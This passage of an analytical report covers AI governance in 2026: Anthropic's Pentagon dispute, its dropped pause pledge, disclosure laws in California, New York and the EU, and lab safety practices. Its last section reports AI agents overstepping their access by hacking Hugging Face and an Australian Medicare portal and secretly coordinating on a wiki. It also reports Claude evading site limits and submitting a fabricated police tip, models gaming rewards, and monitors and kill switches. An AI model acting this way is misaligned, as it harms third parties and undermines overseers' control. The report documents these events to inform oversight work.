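| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The first three rows are compatible. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the broader law depended on what a supplier does to its product, not its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds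 the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay.

The judges disagreed about why the government acted. The Washington majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only after the company refused the clause. Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years without complaint, that the private talks had been polite, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Both accounts can be partly right. The refusal was probably necessary, because advocacy alone had brought no penalty. But customers usually respond to a refused contract term by ending the contract, so Lin's account better explains why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military supplier.

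If the government punished Anthropic for speaking, other developers that want to keep their safeguards have a reason to do so quietly, and their staff have a reason to stay out of the debate. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures threatened to chill professional debate about AI's risks.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Lin's ruling had lifted the order to every federal agency and the boycott by military suppliers. The surviving supply chain risk designation covers Pentagon work, including work by contractors. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported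 in September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude on its classified systems. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the ban. In the spring, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

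In June, within four months of demanding looser limits on the military's use of Claude, the government sought tighter limits on public use. It temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because it believed that somebody had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the warning seems to have come from Amazon's cloud business, and that Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restriction.

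### What allowed Anthropic to refuse

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the boycott was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the ban. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

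But most customers had no connection with the military, and they kept buying. By September Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion, and the Washington judges cited the rise when they questioned how much the designation had hurt the company. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the designation, however.

The courts also limited the damage. Lin suspended Hegseth's boycott on 26 March, 27 days after he announced it, so few contractors had time to remove Claude from their products. Authoritarian rulers who lost Western aid in the 1990s, such as Kenya's, could not ask an American judge to restore it. In April, however, the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC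 v. United States Department of War*.

Many outside supporters filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington, including employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, investors and Catholic theologians. Some feared that they could be next. Lin quoted the trade associations and the AI employees when she explained how the measures discouraged others from speaking. But this support did not make the Pentagon retreat, and Anthropic's success in the California case depended mainly on the government's own statements.

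The refusal is better evidence of the leaders' control than of the safety staff's power. Amodei wanted to refuse, so the staff didn't have to persuade or overrule him. The staff's tests of Claude gave him technical grounds, but another chief executive with the same results might have signed. Cohesive leaders resisted outside pressure, as the regime model predicts, but they did so to keep a safeguard.

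The Pentagon still got AI models on the terms it wanted after Anthropic refused, because OpenAI and Google supplied them. Google's contract at least mentions the two uses that Anthropic refused, perhaps because the dispute had made them a public issue.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 text, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability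 outran safety procedures.

Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company instead publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and reports on its models' risks, and provides for outside review of the reports. It also recommends safety measures for the whole industry. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) adds that the risk reports are due every three to six months and that Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

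Outsiders may learn more under the new policy than they did under the old one. They can check whether a report came out on time and whether the reviewers agreed with it. But if a report describes a serious risk and Anthropic continues training, outsiders can no longer say that the company broke a promise to stop. Anthropic can still choose to delay, as it did with its next model in November.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

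Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would fall behind. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which had not emerged. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

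The argument against pausing alone is reasonable if Anthropic's place among the leading developers makes the others safer, for instance by giving them research to copy. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would apply when stopping put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as an offer to pause whenever its main competitors agreed to do the same.

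thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything, and that Anthropic would from then on make some effort but would not let safety interfere much with its business. If Anthropic cannot make such a commitment, thezvi asks, why should anyone else? Several governments had drawn on frameworks like Anthropic's in writing their AI laws, so weaker promises could also make it harder to argue for strict legal ones.

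Anthropic's stated reasons for the policy change do not mention the Pentagon. Hegseth's ultimatum came the same day as the change, too late to have prompted a long policy document, though the earlier months of negotiation could have influenced it. The Conversation's article presents the two events together and says Anthropic dropped the promise "quietly", but the company announced the new version on its website and Kaplan discussed it with a magazine. The two limits were in a different document, the usage policy, and version 3.0 did not remove them.

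### Why Anthropic resisted an order but not competition

Anthropic lost customers by keeping the two limits, but it could keep training better models. A pause would have stopped that work while its competitors continued, and Anthropic could have lost customers in every industry. The difference in potential losses is therefore part of the explanation, even though Anthropic knew when it refused the Pentagon that Hegseth was threatening far more than the contract.

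Anthropic's argument against pausing alone also applies to the Pentagon dispute. Its refusal did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to, because other developers were ready to supply the military, as Hegseth had told Amodei. Anthropic refused anyway, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It could have defended the pause on the same ground but did not, which suggests that the company will keep a safeguard its competitors lack as long as the safeguard does not threaten its position among the leading developers.

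A demand from an official is also easier to resist than market competition. Hegseth made a specific demand with a deadline, so everyone could see whether Anthropic had given in, and a judge could rule on what he did next. Competition builds up over years without any single decision that a court could suspend or supporters could protest against. The two limits were also easy to describe, whereas the pause depended on the company's own judgement of whether protections were "adequate".

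Strong safety staff did not prevent the change, and some of the most senior people responsible for safety may have wanted it. Kaplan had been in charge of carrying out the earlier policy, and he publicly defended the change. A director also defended it, writing that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company can therefore have ample safety expertise and money and still drop a rule if the people with authority conclude that it does more harm than good. Anthropic's head of safeguards research had resigned a few weeks earlier, warning that "the world is in peril", so at least one senior person was alarmed, though the policy may not have been the cause.

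Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the pause. Under the previous version of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could advise against a change but not block it directly. OpenAI, by contrast, must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes its safety committee's authority. Anthropic needed no outsider's agreement for the February revision, and it had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions.

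## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary and nobody outside the company could enforce it. By then, California, New York and the European Union had begun to give documents like Anthropic's policy some legal force. Under all three sets of rules, a developer writes its own safety framework, publishes it or files it with officials, and faces a penalty for violating it. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes California's law as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence that later regulation would need.

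### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) was enacted in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. xAI would therefore have to count SpaceX's revenue as well as its own.

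These large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models used only internally. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, and can do so in a system card. The system cards for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the models, which would probably break this rule today if the models passed the computing threshold. Google might again argue that its release was experimental, because the law exempts models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, but that argument would be hard to maintain for a model open to the general public.

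Some information goes only to the state, and the public cannot obtain it through records requests. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

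SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could argue over whether the models had deceived OpenAI in this sense, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. The law did not cover xAI's sexual images at all.

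SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer that supplies the Pentagon may therefore not have to disclose the dangers of that work to California.

### Protection for staff who report

The main complaint of the 2024 "right to warn" letter was that whistleblower laws rarely cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 partly addresses this by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so any employee can now report such a breach under California's general whistleblower law.

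Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents get further protection. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. They need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

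These rules provide roughly half of what the letter asked for, because SB 53's special protection does not cover warnings to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, partly over their contact with METR, could not rely on that protection for those conversations alone.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a broader bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators narrow it. She objected that it imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature's amendments copied most of California's definitions. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according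 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than California's in a few places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, will receive the reports. The office can write further reporting rules, and companies need its agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. But New York left out whistleblower protection, so the office will depend more on what companies choose to tell it.

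### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

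The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) places more demands on a company's internal practices than either American law. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, including an estimate of when they will build a model that reaches a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed the framework and record each failure and the reason for it.

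Signatories of the code also promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and their boards must oversee the allocation. By contrast, no regulator enforced OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. The Commission will presume that a company has assigned responsibility for risk properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products.

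The EU code's protection for staff is weaker than California's. The code lists a ban on retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. The EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
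| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Protection for staff | Ban on retaliation, anonymous channel | None of its own | Part of "risk culture", plus the EU directive |
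| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |

The European fines come from the AI Act itself. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose them on model providers, as well as to demand documents, test models and order changes, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

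The code would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in within five days, because it explicitly includes cyberattacks and applies throughout a model's life, including development. It also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 has no such clause, and in California OpenAI's own count of its incidents became part of the case against it.

### How law and staff are supposed to work together

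Before these laws, a researcher who thought a launch would break the company's framework could appeal only to the executives' good faith. Now the researcher can tell them the launch would be illegal. The company's lawyers have a reason to listen, and in the factories Delmas and Toffel studied, lawyers got managers to take regulators seriously.

Regulators also need information from the employees who run a developer's safety tests, because a published summary won't show them that the company cut a two-week test to three days. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers exactly these employees.

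Fines alone would rarely change a company's decision, though Europe's could. In the earlier example, a company skipped a $40 million safety step because outsiders had a 5% chance of finding out and could cost it $500 million, so its expected loss was $25 million. California's $1 million fine adds $50,000 to that. If protected staff raise the chance of discovery to 15%, however, the expected loss passes $75 million and the company takes the step. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million, which brings the expected loss to as much as $55 million even if the chance of discovery stays at 5%.

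Both routes depend on the framework containing a promise that somebody can break.

### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score predates its decision to drop the promise to pause.

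Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. It is fairer to compare the companies with what developers already promise. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and the frameworks often did not make clear who had the final decision.

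Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Before SB 53, companies had a reason to overstate their practices to look responsible, but the law gives their lawyers a reason to put less in writing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 shows that a company may risk little by making its safety framework binding. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by strength, from what it allows to what it requires. They found that it requests tests for a few kinds of risk but requires none. They judged that it prioritized testing in only three of 24 categories of AI risk. That count is too harsh because the categories include environmental harm and inequality, which OpenAI never meant the framework to cover. They also wrote that Altman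 co-led the board's safety committee, though he had left it in 2024.

Their point about authority is stronger. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive may reject the safety advisers' recommendation, and the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI could therefore launch a model against the advice of every safety adviser and still comply with the framework, so a law that punishes breaches would not penalize the launch.

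Neither California nor New York prevents a company from leaving its strictest promises out of the document it publishes under the state's law, as OpenAI did with its commitment to stop development at Critical capability.

### The first accusation and the first big lawsuit

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI then released the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI's framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

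A company's framework binds it much less than a regulation would if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day. A court might not accept the clarification, but SB 53 excuses misleading statements about compliance if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can bring a case, and there is no public sign that he pursued this one.

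Bonta's suit against OpenAI over Hugging Face relied on nuisance and consumer protection law, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions no claim under SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 provides only for penalties, while the older laws also let a judge order changes. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may also have discouraged him.

The complaint also suggests that the new law had not given Bonta enough information. Nearly 11 months after the law took effect, and after serving a subpoena, he wrote that the extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press. The state's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which will be anonymised, are not due until 2027.

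### Objections to the laws

Disclosure laws may lead companies to publish documents without improving safety. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for that approach, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Defenders can answer that a published framework makes any weakening visible. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and large developers in California must now justify such changes. This helps critics, though a justification may have little substance. The European code addresses the problem better because it calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the AI Office can judge whether a framework meets that standard.

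California and New York may struggle to use the information they receive. California sends incident reports to an emergency-management agency, and SB 53 does not provide for inspectors. New York's levy on developers gives its new office a budget that does not depend on how much the legislature chooses to provide. But how much the office can do with the money will depend on whether it can hire people who understand the tests, and it will have to compete with AI companies for them.

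Compliance costs could also favor large developers. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The current law places only a small burden on smaller developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report incidents, but it does not need a framework. The European code also allows simpler compliance for small firms.

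A bigger problem may be that the revenue threshold excludes some developers of highly capable models. A well-funded company could train one of the world's most capable models, use it only for research, and sell too little to reach $500 million. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

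SB 53 and the European code both require some reporting on models that developers use internally, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what information to give. It proposes asking developers how long models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Companies worry that the answers would help competitors, so the paper suggests publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators.

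### The case for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that disclosure cannot be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and the rest take expertise to interpret. It proposes that independent auditors examine internal documents, interview staff and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's finances. It describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice in AI reaches the first, where auditors mostly rely on what the company gives them. The leading developers should soon reach the second, where auditors have more access and review the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

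SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers describe how they use outside assessors, but neither requires them to hire any. Such a requirement could still fail, because there are too few qualified auditors and an auditor whose income depends on the company has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that can revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so their employers could gain from such a system.

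Insurers could do some of the checking instead. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers in other industries have audited clients and enforced safety codes, but have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged clients to hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers would help most if governments required developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer, which could not lose clients to a rival that charged less and checked less.

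The factories under the Clean Air Act kept their promises more reliably when inspectors watched them closely. The two state laws require promises and reports from developers but create no inspectors. The European Commission has had the power to examine models only since August. Outsiders can find problems that a developer has missed. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic voluntarily let David Rein of METR spend three weeks attacking part of the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and he found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

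## Agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Incident-reporting laws work only if somebody notices an incident and reports it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly failed at both steps when AI agents got into other people's computer systems during testing. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. Most of these agents were trying to finish tasks set by researchers, but by unauthorised means. Both companies employ many safety staff, and both faced intense scrutiny after July. They differed in how quickly they noticed the incidents, told those affected and changed their practices.

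### OpenAI's incidents

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which they were supposed to do. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared server. The security team repaired it and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the outage did not know what the first team had seen. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. Staff linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July the company told Hugging Face and the public.

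So the safety staff knew weeks earlier, but the information did not reach anyone who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation alongside OpenAI's.

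OpenAI took much longer to admit a second episode. From late May, its agents posted about 17,000 messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where they coordinated and shared answers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the posting stopped the next day. Somebody at OpenAI probably knew in June, but the company acknowledged the episode only on 5 September, a day after outside researchers published a report on it. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in documents such as system cards.

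In the third episode, on 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, after failing to find how much the country spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files to the portal, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Its agents also used the websites of three other Australian government agencies in ways that worried the company less, and the material at one of them appears to have been public.

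OpenAI found the Medicare breach while checking its earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face incident. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. On 1 September Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not mention the breach, though nothing public establishes that he knew about it. On 10 September OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

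The Australian government was also slow to act. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia read the email on 11 September, told the national signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the following day in New York. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings.

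### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, so the findings must have reached someone with authority within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude had reached the open internet. The earliest dated from April, so nobody had noticed it for about three months. Anthropic published the cases on 30 July.

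Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a contractor had mistakenly left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems. After searching a much larger set of records, Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases happened in tests built by the same contractor, and that Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. Claude's behavior also contributed. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

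Anthropic's report of 9 October described milder behaviour on many more websites, some run by American government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the main pattern was that Claude worked around obstacles instead of stopping. It submitted real forms that it was supposed to leave unsent, ran commands on a university's server, and obtained public data that normally costs money. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House and the agencies.

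On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone matching the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic thinks Claude was writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. Claude's intent matters for retraining the model, but a detective who followed the lead would have wasted time either way.

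### How long each company took

| Incident | Agent acted | Company found out | Those affected heard | Days to find | Days to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 1 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 | 30 |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October | 72 | 11 at most |

Anthropic took longer to find the police tip than OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach, but it told the people affected more quickly. Philadelphia's police department still called the delay "unacceptable". Finding one false form among hundreds of millions of records is difficult, and better software can help, but OpenAI's 30-day delay was mostly a decision about when to disclose the breach.

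That decision is also easier to change. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours (The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*). Had it done the same with the Medicare incident, the Australian government would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

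### OpenAI's two training pauses

Right after the Hugging Face discovery, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the newest models it planned to release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended.

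Hugging Face and the company's own Preparedness Framework were the two reasons for the pause. On 7 August, staff had concluded that Astra, then in development, might have reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which applies even before release. The threshold gave safety staff a written rule to cite, although the largest run probably could not have gone ahead unchanged after July anyway.

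OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The extra checks add roughly 20% to the computing needed for that work. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

In September, within weeks of the new system's introduction, a research model found a gap in its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. It is unclear whether the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.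 Unlike the May warning, which never reached the right people, this one reached them promptly, but they did not know who should act, even though OpenAI had promised in August to write clearer rules about who could stop a run.

OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. When training resumed, the models had no live internet access. The company also built Control Room, a central system that every model must consult before it produces more output. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds, even if the job does not respond. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models are blocked until it is working again (The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*).

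The procedures that followed give reviewers more chances to object. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Previously, OpenAI's main formal checks came at release, although the summer's worst failures happened in research.

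It is less certain how much authority the reviews give safety staff. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. A rule that a model cannot advance if the reviewers object would give safety staff more authority.

### What Anthropic paused, and when

On 18 August, the day OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need one because its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Thirteen days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and that some of it was still on hold. That pause was probably under way when Anthropic made its argument.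 The company may have meant that it needed no general halt, which would be true, but the August coverage would have given readers the wrong idea.

Anthropic's post also describes steps the company took before the summer's incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because staff saw the model learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were producing flawed tasks faster than they could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and returned them to use only after fixing them. The same spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

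These measures did not cover the tests that outside contractors ran, during which Claude got online. In its post, Anthropic acknowledges this gap and reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks. After the October findings, it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. As a result, staff can no longer test how a model behaves on the real web, where customers will use it.

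### Which changes came before the criticism

| Change | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training | February | Its own staff's observations |
| Anthropic freezes changes to training tasks | April | Its own staff's observations |
| Anthropic stops hacking tests | 23 July | Its own review, begun after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Announced 18 August | Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
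| OpenAI promises rules for disclosing misalignment | 5 September | Outside researchers' report on the wiki |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September | An alert from its own monitor |
| OpenAI promises immediate notice | By 6 October | The Australian government's complaints |
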